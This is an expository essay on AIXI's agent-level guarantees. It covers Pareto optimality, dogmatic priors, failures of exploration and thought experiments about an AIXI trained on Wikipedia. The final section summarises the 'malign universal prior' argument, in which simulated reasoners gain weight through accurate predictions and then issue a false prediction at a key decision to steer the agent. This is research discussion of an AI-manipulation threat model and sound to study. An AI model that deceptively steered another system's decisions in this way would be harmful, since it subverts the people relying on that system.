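AIXI's guarantees as an agent are much weaker than its guarantees as a predictor. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but this doesn't establish how much reward it would earn in the actual world. Hutter also proved several other optimality properties. Later work showed that one of these properties holds for every policy, even bad ones, and that another depends on the choice of reference machine.

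### The value of a policy

The AIXI equation adds up rewards until the end of a fixed lifetime. Most later theorems use discounting instead, which gives a reward less weight the later it comes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before cycle $t$, as

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\, r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

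The number $\gamma_k$ is the weight of the reward in cycle $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that might happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value in the same range.

Under geometric discounting, each cycle counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, say 0.9. An agent that receives 0.5 in every cycle then has a value of 0.5. An agent that receives nothing for ten cycles and 1 in every cycle after that has a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the steady 0.5 is worth more. The agent's effective horizon is the stretch of upcoming cycles that carries nearly all the total weight. In this example, the next 29 cycles carry about 95% of it.

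At the start, a policy's value in the mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

AIXI is the policy that maximizes this average, which Genewein and colleagues call the precise sense in which it is optimal. The same holds after any history, with the updated weights in place of the prior ones, so an AIXI that has read Wikipedia makes the choice that is best on average under its updated weights.

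The best choice given the evidence can be wrong, as in the earlier example with three programs, and it can even be fatal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?". A player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will be answering yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

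### Pareto optimality

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy cannot exist because its weighted average performance over all environments would be higher than AIXI's, which is already the highest possible.

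*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, a policy that always chooses the first action on its list is Pareto optimal. Any policy that does better in some environment must choose a different action after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses the first action at that point, and 0 forever if it chooses any other. The second policy does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Every policy has them, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from a policy that always chooses the first action.

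Hutter had also proved a more demanding version, balanced Pareto optimality. If a policy beats AIXI in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, once each gain and loss is multiplied by the prior weight of its environment. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify our world, which is surely an underestimate. Its prior weight is then $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A human could earn the maximum reward in our world while AIXI earned nothing, and a weighted loss of about $10^{-301}$ across all other worlds would satisfy the theorem. People are adapted to our world and would do badly in most others, so the theorem allows them to beat AIXI in ours, the only world where the two would be compared.

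### Environments in which some policy can learn

Hutter's 2002 paper has a more informative result about learning. He calls a policy self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every one of them, even though the policy isn't given the environment's identity. Not every class has such a policy. Hutter proved that if a class does have one, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

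The proof rests on an inequality that resembles the dominance bound for prediction. For any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\xi} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\big)$$

Here $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible value in $\mu$, and $V^\xi_\mu$ is the value the Bayes-optimal policy achieves there. The sum on the right is the average amount by which $\pi$ falls short of the best. If that average shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows, the left-hand side must too.

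In prediction, a prior weight of $2^{-K}$ adds only $K$ bits to the loss bound, but in the bound for action it multiplies the average shortfall by $2^K$. For an environment of only 100 bits, the factor is about $10^{30}$, so the average shortfall must be extremely small before the bound rules anything out. The theorem guarantees success in the limit, but almost nothing over any lifetime relevant to the Wikipedia claim.

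Hutter works through the case of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. "Ergodic" means that some policy visits every state repeatedly, so the agent can always get back from a bad state. A simple policy learns such a world by acting at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ cycles of a lifetime of $m$, estimating the rules from what it sees, and then following the best plan for those rules. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by a constant times $m^{-1/3}$. If the lifetime is a million cycles, the policy acts at random for 10,000 of them, and the shortfall is one hundredth of the constant.

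No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, because some of them contain mistakes that can't be undone. In one environment, taking action A in the first cycle leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to 0 forever. In another, the outcomes are swapped. Every policy fails in one of the two. Hutter's theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, whose mixture covers all computable environments. *Universal Intelligence* describes AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in ergodic decision processes and prediction problems, but this is true of an agent whose mixture contains only the class in question. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI itself isn't guaranteed to succeed even with a row of slot machines unless one assumes more about the reference machine.

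### The Legg-Hutter measure

One could object that the real world is a single case and that intelligence is about breadth. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *Universal Intelligence* turns this into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

A policy's score is the sum of its values in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The 2007 version caps the total reward in each environment at 1, so it needs no discounting. A chess computer such as Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns reward in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it picks up simple regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would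 score, but they suggest that the score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

AIXI gets the top score because the sum is the value of $\pi$ in the universal mixture, the quantity that AIXI maximizes by definition. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. In this sense, AIXI is provably at least as intelligent as any human, even before any training on Wikipedia, but the proof consists of scoring all agents by AIXI's own objective.

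The choice of weights is disputed. *Universal Intelligence* justifies them by Ockham's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a reason for this particular formula.

Even someone who accepts the razor must choose a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can reverse the ranking of agents. Suppose AIXI, using its own machine, begins with action A, and consider an environment where A leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some universal machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. A similar construction produces a machine under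 which a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest intelligence score of any policy.

### The dogmatic prior

Those results change the machine in the measure but not the agent. Leike and Hutter also changed the machine inside AIXI while keeping the measure fixed, which raises a bigger problem for predicting what AIXI would do.

They start with any computable policy $\pi$, which may be as silly as one likes. Then they define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$, the environment switches to a reward of 0 and never switches back. Leike and Hutter call this state "hell". Finally they build a new mixture that gives hell-for-the-disobedient a large share of the weight and the ordinary mixture a small one:

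$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The prior $\xi'$ is still universal, because every computable environment has positive weight in $\xi$. An agent that maximizes expected reward under $\xi'$ is therefore AIXI with an unusual reference machine.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The weights, rescaled to sum to one, are 100/101 for $\nu$ and 1/101 for $\xi$. Suppose that following $\pi$ has a value of 0.3 under the ordinary mixture, and that another course of action would have a value of 0.9.

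| Choice | Value under $\nu$ (weight 100/101) | Value under $\xi$ (weight 1/101) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Depart from $\pi$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Since no value exceeds 1, departing from $\pi$ can never be worth more than 1/101. AIXI will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01. If that value falls below 0.01, departing may be worth more, and AIXI may stop following $\pi$.

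Experience doesn't cure the agent. While it obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give exactly the same probabilities to every percept, so Bayes' rule leaves their ratio at a hundred to one forever. The only experiment that could tell them apart is an act of disobedience, which the agent expects to be ruinous. (Whether reading about the world could weaken such a fear is a separate matter.)

The same prior is excellent for predicting Wikipedia. It gives the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, or 1/200, so by the dominance bound its total log loss on any text of any length exceeds the ordinary mixture's by at most $\log_2 200$, which is less than 8 bits. The machine from the previous section that put ten billion ones before its programs was far worse, though even that one would have recovered with enough text.

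Two differences between predicting and acting explain the contrast. A factor of 200 adds only a handful of bits to a predictor's total log loss, but an agent chooses by comparing expected rewards, where a factor of 100 can decide every choice it makes. A predictor also sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so it corrects its mistakes, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

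Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly. Take a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns 1/3 on average, and an AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy will stick to it, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. The agent's internal mixture could still assign probabilities close to 1 to the correct bits. So an AIXI could predict the next letter of an encyclopedia at a superhuman level and still answer wrongly. The problem goes away if the agent maximizes only the next cycle's reward. At a bit where the policy errs, obeying it has an expected reward near zero, so the threat gives the agent almost no reason to obey.

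Leike and Hutter describe another bad machine for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Its programs start with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. These bits come from coin tosses, so to AIXI every action is equivalent to a random one. All policies then have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

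*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for whether an agent such as AIXI learns to act well in the long run. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

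Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property in the class of all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example shows how this can happen. An agent has a lever that pays 0.5 in every cycle. It also has a door, which may at some point unlock and give access to a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Trying the door costs one cycle's pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the lever has a value of 0.5. If the door is open with probability $p$, and the agent would otherwise go back to the lever for good, trying it has a value of

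$$0.9\,\big(p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.5\big) = 0.45 + 0.45\,p$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ is greater than 1/9. Suppose there is one hypothesis for each cycle in which the door might unlock, and one on which it never does. The weights of these hypotheses add up to a finite number, so the total weight on unlocking later than cycle $t$ shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. Each failed attempt eliminates the hypotheses on which the door should already have been open. Eventually the remaining hypotheses on which the door unlocks have a combined probability below 1/9, and the agent stays at the lever forever, even if the door unlocks a thousand cycles later.

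The agent is acting correctly by its own standards, since each further attempt has a lower expected value than another pull of the lever. Leike and Hutter note that it does learn the value of its own policy, in that its estimate of how much reward it will get by continuing to follow that policy converges to the truth. The theorem doesn't cover its estimates for actions it doesn't take.

### Agents that keep exploring

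Other agents do better in the long run because they explore more than expected reward would justify. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a method that dates from 1933. The agent keeps the same mixture as a Bayesian agent, but instead of averaging over the environments, it picks one at random, with probabilities equal to their current weights. It acts as if that environment were real for one effective horizon, then picks again. In the door example, a hypothesis that the door has unlocked keeps its weight until the agent tests it. The agent therefore has a fixed chance of picking that hypothesis each time, and will eventually try the handle.

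Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, whatever the prior. A dogmatic prior only delays this convergence. They don't give a rate of convergence and think none is likely to exist for so broad a class.

The delay can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 cycles, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine every time and forgoes 10 units of reward compared with an agent that knew the best machine. Thompson sampling keeps trying the others until it finds the one that pays 1, and forgoes about 500. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore the better choice here for someone with limited time.

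Stronger guarantees need further conditions. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, given a computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. If a policy settles into a routine, there is some environment where the best reward requires a long detour that the routine never takes. Random exploration makes such rewards harder to miss, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that explores this way and meets the strong standard as long as its effective horizon stays bounded. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal under the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. The difficulty is the long horizon, which grows in proportion to the agent's age, so each worthwhile period of exploration takes up a fixed share of its life.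 *Universal Intelligence* describes a nearly identical discount as appealing because people also seem to plan further ahead as they get older.

All of these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, which is a defect for any agent acting in a world like ours. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an agent in a trap still meets the guarantees, because the best policy from inside the trap would do just as badly. An agent that destroys itself in the first cycle and receives 0 reward ever after is asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, in case one of them contains treasure.

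A better result is possible if the agent can always recover most of what it has lost by switching to the best policy. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, the agent's average reward per cycle approaches that of the best-informed policy. The assumption is reasonable for a video game with a restart button, but it fails for a chemist who heats a flask to see what happens, because an explosion could do permanent harm.

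According to the theorems, a Bayesian agent may never discover what it is missing, while an exploring agent will discover it if it survives. Adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, does alleviate AIXI's failure to converge, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says, but the resulting agent is more reckless than AIXI and is not the one in the claim about Wikipedia.

### Would a natural reference machine avoid the problem?

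Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would use the machines in these proofs, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. The action-scrambling machine has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime, and the dogmatic one has a built-in threat of eternal punishment. *Universal Intelligence* had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter which of two agents scores higher, but predicted that among simple machines the effect on highly intelligent agents would be minor.

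There is a good argument for this, at least in the case of dogmatic priors. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes every departure from some policy differs by only a few characters from one that punishes obedience to it. The two programs have similar lengths and so similar weights, and their threats roughly cancel. To get a dogmatic prior, someone has to make one of the threats a hundred times more probable than everything else combined.

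But it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes dogmatic machines. Markus Müller tried to single out the natural machines by how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and an ordinary machine can each run the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the ordinary machine. The test might also let some dogmatic machines through. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can run the ordinary machine with an interpreter about 7 bits long. The length of the interpreter in the other direction depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the ordinary machine and the policy $\pi$. "Always do nothing" has a very short description, so a machine that is dogmatic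 about doing nothing could pass a test that a machine with a more complicated policy would fail.

The dogmatic prior results from a particular choice of programming language. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still maintain that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles, but those principles don't determine which language to use.

A natural machine wouldn't restore asymptotic optimality either, since Orseau's result covers every fixed prior. With a sensible prior, though, the failure looks much less alarming, because the agent would ignore only doors it has good reason to think are locked. People do the same, and few would call them stupid for it. The defenders' reply is plausible here, and probably right about the kind of AIXI most people have in mind, but it rests on a judgement about ordinary programming languages that nobody has proved.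 Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which may still serve as a gold standard once someone settles what it is relative to.

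## Thought experiments about an agent that reads Wikipedia

No theorem covers an agent that reads an encyclopedia and then starts acting on tasks. Nobody can run that experiment either, but AIXI's definition is precise enough that we can deduce much of what would happen.

### Reading the file one byte at a time

AIXI reads enwik9 over a billion cycles, receiving one byte and a constant reward in each. Its definition requires it to output an action in every cycle, even while it reads, so its trainers have to decide what to do with these actions.

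They could let AIXI choose its actions and ignore what it chooses. It would then finish its training with a billion cycles of evidence that its actions have no effect, which would stop being true once the text ended. This would do little damage, because a program in which actions start to matter when the text ends is perhaps 50 bits longer than one in which they never matter, and the first visible effect of an action would rule out the shorter program. It is simpler to override AIXI and record the same idle signal in every cycle, and the rest of this discussion assumes this is done.

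The size of the constant reward also matters. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. If the trainers give 1 in every cycle, AIXI has good reason to expect the maximum reward for idling, so it will keep idling after the text ends. If they give 0, it has almost nothing to lose by trying something else, unlike the agent that ignored the door and settled for a steady reward of 0.5 from the lever. A reward of 0 is therefore better if the trainers want AIXI to do something after reading.

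### The programs that survive

Every program that remains after training outputs the billion bytes exactly, including the spelling mistakes and the vandalism. The crudest one stores the file uncompressed and is about 8 billion bits long. If the shortest is a billion bits long, the crudest has $2^{-7{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times its weight and can be ignored. The programs with significant weight all compress the text, possibly in very different ways.

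The program at one extreme models only the text's statistics. It contains a description of English, the usual structure of an article and many individual facts, followed by a long list of corrections for everything the description gets wrong or leaves open. It represents the fact that Paris is in France as a rule that makes some words likely after others.

At the other extreme, a program could simulate a world until it contains Wikipedia's editors, then copy out what they typed. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses a similar case, in which programs predict what one person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning. Simulating the universe takes by far the most computation, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight, and the universe may have had much simpler initial conditions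 than the Earth. Xu thinks the universe program could well be the shortest, even though it would need complicated instructions for finding the typing.

By a rough calculation, a program needs about 360 bits to single out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe at one particular second, since the universe has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{89}$ cubic millimetres and is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. The program also needs a rule for turning the magnetised patches of a disk into bytes. Even if everything together takes a million bits, that is a thousandth of the length of the shortest surviving program, which is a billion bits.

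Chance could add more to the simulation's length. If the laws of physics are deterministic and the initial conditions are simple, the simulation needs no list of corrections and is hundreds of millions of bits shorter than the statistical program. But if chance affects which species evolve, who is born and which word an editor picks, the program must also specify enough of these outcomes to produce this exact text, and that list could be very long.

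There is an argument that the simulation should still do well. Suppose that the world is a computable random process and that Wikipedia is a typical product of it. Then no predictor fixed in advance is likely to give the text a much higher probability than the true process does. The chance that it gives the text at least $2^k$ times the probability is at most $2^{-k}$. This also holds for AIXI's whole mixture, so it covers all rival programs at once. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe the laws, the initial conditions and the location of the text. A statistical program can then beat the simulation only if its length and its corrections together come within about a million bits of what the true process needs for its chance events. If those chance events take a billion bits, the program's total must be within about a tenth of a percent of that figure.

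This suggests that most of the weight would end up on programs that contain something like the world. The argument depends on guesses, though, since nobody knows how long a complete description of physics would be, or whether Wikipedia has a computable source. Many programs also fall between the extremes, such as one that models cities, chemistry and the habits of editors without simulating any atoms.

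### What the text leaves open about actions

Every program that survives the training takes the agent's actions as input, but the training has tested it on only one input, a billion idle signals in a row. We can add to any such program an instruction to give a reward of 1 forever once the agent sends signal 17. The longer program still prints the same text during training, so it survives too. If the instruction takes 40 bits, the longer program has $2^{-40}$ times the weight of the original, and a billion bytes of training do not change this ratio. Other instructions of about the same length make signal 17 switch on a motor, or turn all later text into Latin. Wikipedia contains no evidence for or against any of them. AIXI could learn from it that penicillin kills bacteria, but not which of its signals, if any, would give a patient penicillin.

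AIXI's first free action therefore depends largely on its reference machine. An instruction that rewards anything except idling is probably shorter than one that rewards signal 17, but in some programming languages it could be longer. The probabilities are minute, but after a billion rewards of zero there may be little else to distinguish the actions, and AIXI will pick the one with the highest expected reward however small the difference.

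A dogmatic prior, under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from some policy, would also persist through the training. Suppose the policy is to idle. Because the agent idles throughout training, the environment that would punish a departure and the ordinary mixture give every byte the same probability. Even if Wikipedia contained an article that explained dogmatic priors and called the punishment absurd, reading it would not weaken AIXI's belief in the punishment, because both hypotheses gave the article's text the same probability.

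### What interaction would have to add

How much experience would the agent still need? The answer depends on the set-up, but it is possible to count bits in simple cases.

Suppose the trainers connect 256 signals to the 256 possible characters in an arbitrary order and show the agent whatever it types. There are $256!$ possible orders, so specifying the right one takes about 1,684 bits. Each new signal the agent tries reveals one assignment, and after 255 of them it knows the last one by elimination, which is little practice compared with the billion bytes it has read. It could need even fewer trials if the signals follow the same character code as the text. A program that prints Wikipedia already contains that code in some form, and might need only 50 extra bits to apply it to the actions. A few keystrokes would then be enough to confirm it. So reading can speed up learning about actions,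 even though it provides no direct evidence about them, because it shortens the descriptions of some hypotheses about them.

Learning what earns a reward could take much longer. Suppose there are a million equally likely goals the trainer might have in mind. Identifying the right one takes about 20 bits, and each yes-or-no answer from the trainer gives at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 20 well-chosen questions. If the trainer rewards only achieving the exact goal and gives no other hint, the agent will need about half a million attempts on average. Some goals may remain impossible to tell apart however long the training lasts. For example, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the trainer believes to be correct" earn the same rewards until the trainer is wrong about something.

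These figures measure only information, not the harm from mistakes, which is small for an agent that types characters but could be very large for one that mixes chemicals. A dogmatic prior could also keep the agent from making the attempts, by leading it to expect disaster if it departs from a particular policy. One rewarded departure would refute that expectation, but the trainers might have to force the agent to make it.

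### What the words would refer to

One suggestion for giving AIXI human knowledge is to feed it the raw Internet Archive. AIXI should need only a fixed number of bits to learn an unfamiliar format, after which it can read everything in that format. The objection is that an ideal predictor's knowledge consists entirely of expectations about its own future observations. To AIXI, "light is a wave" is a string of 15 characters, and after reading it many times, AIXI expects certain other characters nearby. It has no reason yet to expect bright and dark stripes in a camera image when a lamp shines through two slits, because it has never had a camera and has no data linking camera images to the word "light". Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem.

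How serious the problem is for AIXI depends on which programs have survived. A purely statistical program represents "light" only as a word with typical neighbours, so a camera would be an entirely new source of data. A program that simulates the editors' world already contains light, lamps and cameras. When the trainers attach a camera, this program only needs extra bits to specify where in its world the new observations come from and how the camera encodes images. At the rates above, that might take a few hundred bits for the location and some thousands more for the encoding. An uncompressed one-megapixel photograph has 24 million bits, so one picture could be more than enough to connect the words to the images.

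The objection is stronger against programs that people could run. A computable approximation can't search through all possible worlds for one that fits both the text and the camera input, so somebody would probably have to do much of the work of connecting the two before the program could use the archive.

### How much an agent could learn from text

In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky makes the best-known case that a sufficiently intelligent observer needs very little data. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in what turns out to be a message from outside the universe. It stops after almost seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and years later two theories remain. The grid either shows a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular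 automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives that fits only the projection theory and shows that the objects move. A third gives information about their acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky concludes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that inference has a limit, because one bit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. But he argues that this limit, which he identifies with Solomonoff induction, is far above anything people achieve. Enwik9 is about 1,900 times as long as the first grid, and people wrote it to be understood.

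The example of the apple is weaker than it sounds when applied to AIXI, because every computable theory is among AIXI's hypotheses before it sees any frames. What matters is how much weight each theory has. Newton's theory of gravity is much shorter to write down than Einstein's, and for an apple in a room the two make practically the same predictions. If Einstein's theory takes 500 bits more, it has $2^{-500}$ times the weight of Newton's until some observation separates them. Three frames of an apple don't separate them, but Wikipedia might, because it reports that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory can't account for, and it also prints Einstein's equations.

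Unlike AIXI, the people in the story also had mathematics, physics and minds that had developed in a rich world before the first star flickered. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* goes further and argues that a superintelligence without any knowledge is mathematically impossible. An intelligent system has to build its inferences step by step, and it can skip steps only by reusing what it has already learned. The essay's example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed, but trying every route through a few hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

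This is a good argument about real machines, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition can compare infinitely many programs in no time. The essay's separate point about missing information does apply, because no amount of computation can recover a fact that left no trace in the text. Its claim that a learner's initial biases are a form of built-in knowledge applies too. AIXI's only built-in knowledge is its preference for programs that are short on its reference machine, and this preference may or may not suit our world.

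In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He uses this to challenge the common assumption that a system trained on human writing can become at most as capable as the writers. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Similarly, a scientist can report an experimental result that nobody could have predicted, and a person can make a mistake without knowing in advance which mistake it will be.

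AIXI would benefit fully from factoring when a text gives the product of two primes and then lists the primes. If each prime has 1,000 bits, a predictor that can't factor needs nearly 1,000 bits for the first one, and can then find the other by division. A predictor that can factor needs only one bit, to specify which prime comes first. A factoring program that tries every divisor is very short, perhaps a few hundred bits, so it would save more bits than it takes up the first time such a list appeared. The program would be far too slow to be practical on any computer, but AIXI ignores running time.

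Yudkowsky also says that predicting text is harder than being a human, which commenters on the essay dispute. One notes that a task's difficulty depends on the level of performance required. Humans also don't perfectly predict the signals from their own retinas, but they do it well enough to live. The argument about AIXI needs only the weaker claim that predictions keep improving as ability rises above the human level, which is hard to deny.

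*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for years without discovering the laws behind them, which Johannes Kepler later found in his data. An AI that had to predict each new entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it discovered those laws itself, and Brahe's understanding would not limit what it could discover. In AIXI's terms, suppose that simple extrapolation leaves 6 bits of uncertainty about each position of Mars, and the correct orbit leaves 2. A program that uses 2,000 extra bits to describe the orbit matches the weight of the extrapolating program after 500 entries and exceeds it from then on.

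The supplement adds that language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. This failure is evidence about how those models learn. It doesn't apply to an ideal predictor, which gives more weight to a shorter explanation whenever one exists.

A more relevant difference for the Wikipedia claim is that Brahe recorded raw measurements whose pattern he didn't know, while Wikipedia's articles mostly repeat published conclusions because its rules forbid original research. Wikipedia also contains a lot of data, such as census figures, the properties of chemicals and the orbits of asteroids, and AIXI would find any short rule that fits these numbers. But experts have already studied most of these tables, and nobody knows how many undiscovered laws they contain. The argument from Brahe shows that AIXI could surpass the people it learns from, but not how much it could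 discover from Wikipedia.

### Predicting people and stating facts

A perfect predictor of text may still be a poor source of new knowledge. Suppose AIXI reads an encyclopedia from 1980 and then must continue an article that begins "Peptic ulcers are caused by". Doctors at the time blamed stress and stomach acid. Over the next few years, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium as the main cause. Even if AIXI's best program simulates human stomachs in full detail, including the bacteria in them, AIXI will predict "stress", because that is what an editor in 1980 would write.

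Predicting what Wikipedia's editors would write gives the correct answer when the editors reliably know the truth. For example, if AIXI has to continue a table of solar eclipses after the row for 6 February 2027, the best prediction for the next date is 2 August 2027. That date is also correct, because astronomers can calculate eclipses accurately and editors copy their results.

For most of an encyclopedia, predicting the text better also means getting more facts right. This isn't true of questions that nobody has answered or that most people get wrong. On these, a mediocre predictor might occasionally give a better answer than the writers by accident, just as a child who says "goed" follows the past-tense rule more consistently than an adult does. A better predictor learns the exceptions, including human errors.

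A cleverer prompt doesn't obviously help. If the trainers started with the title page of a medical textbook from 2050, AIXI would predict what the person who wrote that page would write next, and a text from 1980 with such a title page probably came from a novelist or from someone testing a predictor. AIXI's best program might contain the correct answer, but the trainers would have to describe the page they want so precisely that they would already need to know much of that answer.

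This difficulty mainly affects AIXI as a predictor. As an agent, AIXI chooses the action with the best expected consequences, not the most likely text. If it were rewarded for curing patients, a program that contained the bacterium would lead it to try antibiotics even though no editor recommended them. It would first need everything that only interaction can supply, such as knowledge of which action gives a patient the drug. Its trainers would also need a way to recognise success. They could count cured patients, but when nobody can check the answer to a question, they could reward only answers that sound right to them.

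The text also may not determine the answer. Two programs may output the same encyclopedia but imply different causes of ulcers, in which case AIXI will correctly divide its probability between them. A scientist would run an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed, but a reader has to rely on the experiments that other people chose to do and report. Articles on bacteria, acid and the effects of antibiotics may contain some of the clues, and AIXI would be better than anyone at combining them, but whether such clues are sufficient has to be determined separately for each question.

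### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior could actively mislead anyone who relies on it for important decisions. Xu's essay sets out the argument in detail. It starts from the fact that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world, and some of these worlds contain intelligent beings. A very short program can produce such a world. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can be written in 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu estimates that 8 bytes might specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and 2 bytes a rule for reading the program's output from one of the cells. He puts the total at 10 to 1,000 bytes.

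The inhabitants of such a world might discover that its laws are simple, and infer that somebody's universal prior gives it substantial weight. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they could look for a place where an agent uses this prior to make decisions. They could simulate that place and make their own world's output match what the agent observes. After a long run of correct predictions, their world would have a large share of the weight. Then, at an important decision, they could output a false prediction that leads the agent to do what they want.

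Such a roundabout program could still be shorter than a direct one. Xu gives the analogy of a programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any program in this language is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a command to run it. Similarly, the shortest program that prints Wikipedia might simulate another world whose inhabitants simulate ours. The direct program has to specify which part of which planet to read, but the roundabout one can omit some of this information because the inhabitants would already be looking for important decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable reference machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important, so concentrating on these cases would save 30 to 40 bits.

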